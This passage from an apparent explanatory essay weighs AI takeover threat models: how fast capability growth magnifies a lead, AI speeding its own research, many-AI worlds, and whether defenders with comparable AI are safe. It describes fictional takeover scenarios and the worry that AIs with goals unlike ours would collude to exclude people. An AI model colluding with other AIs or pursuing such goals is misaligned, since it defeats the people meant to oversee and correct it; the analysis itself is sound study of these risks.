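A lead of three months also means more when progress is faster. Suppose that capability were measurable on a single scale and doubled at a steady rate. The leader would then be ahead by these factors:

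| Time for capability to double | With a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| 3 months | 2 | 4 |
| 1 month | 8 | 64 |

AI is already speeding up its own development. METR, an independent AI evaluation group, had access to Anthropic's internal data for an assessment published in November 2026. It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with research. At that pace, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead did before. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

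Doubling the pace falls far short of the bottom row of the table. AI also did much worse when it had to come up with the ideas. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. These results suggest that AI probably can't yet carry out the whole cycle of research by itself, though models have been improving so quickly that this may soon change.

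Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects many AIs of roughly equal power rather than a single dominant one. One reason is that extra intelligence may bring diminishing returns, so a model eight times as capable could be less than eight times as powerful. Another is that hardware takes time to build. Millidge also expects weaker AIs to form coalitions against any AI that threatens to dominate. But a world of many AIs would have its own dangers, including competition that gradually erodes the values people gave them.

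### When defenders have comparable AI

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticises the AI 2027 takeover scenario for assuming that one side's abilities grow rapidly while everyone else's stay roughly the same. In the scenario, cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. Buterin argues that people with medicine that good would also have much better defences against an AI.

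Kraus makes a similar complaint about the story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Its fictional AI, Sable, can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem, yet its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects AI when things start to go wrong. An AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis appeared in November 2026. By then, outside evaluators were already examining the leading companies' systems, and governments were openly discussing loss of control. That is much more scrutiny than Sable faced, though it may still be too little.

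Comparable AI would help defenders most against an attacker that relies on speed, because their machines could watch for an attack and respond at the same pace. It would also prevent the attacker from outgrowing them if their resources increased as fast as the attacker's. It helps less where the defence depends on slow physical or political work. Two equally good AIs might find the same software flaw on the same day, but the attacker could use it at once, while the defender would still have to get millions of people to install the fix.

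Attackers and defenders in computer security may not be evenly matched even if they have equally capable AI. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. Attackers choose when and whom to strike and need only one success, but defenders design their own networks and can watch everything that happens on them. Lohn concluded that AI would strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, and that no single answer about which side benefits applies to the whole field.

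The most serious objection is that the defenders' AI might not be on their side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to collude and exclude people, since nobody would know how to steer any of them well enough. Karnofsky likewise thought that a balance of power among companies and governments would not help if their AIs had goals different from ours and cooperated with each other. Kraus replies that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and that it needn't be perfect to prevent large-scale collusion.

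Suppose five companies each have a leading AI, and each AI has a 20 per cent chance of being badly misaligned. If the causes are independent, the chance that all five are misaligned is 1 in 3,125. If the cause is a single flaw in a training method they all use, the chance is close to 20 per cent. The companies' methods are similar in many ways, so the first figure is too low. Defenders would be safer with AIs trained by different teams using different methods, even if some were a few months behind the best.
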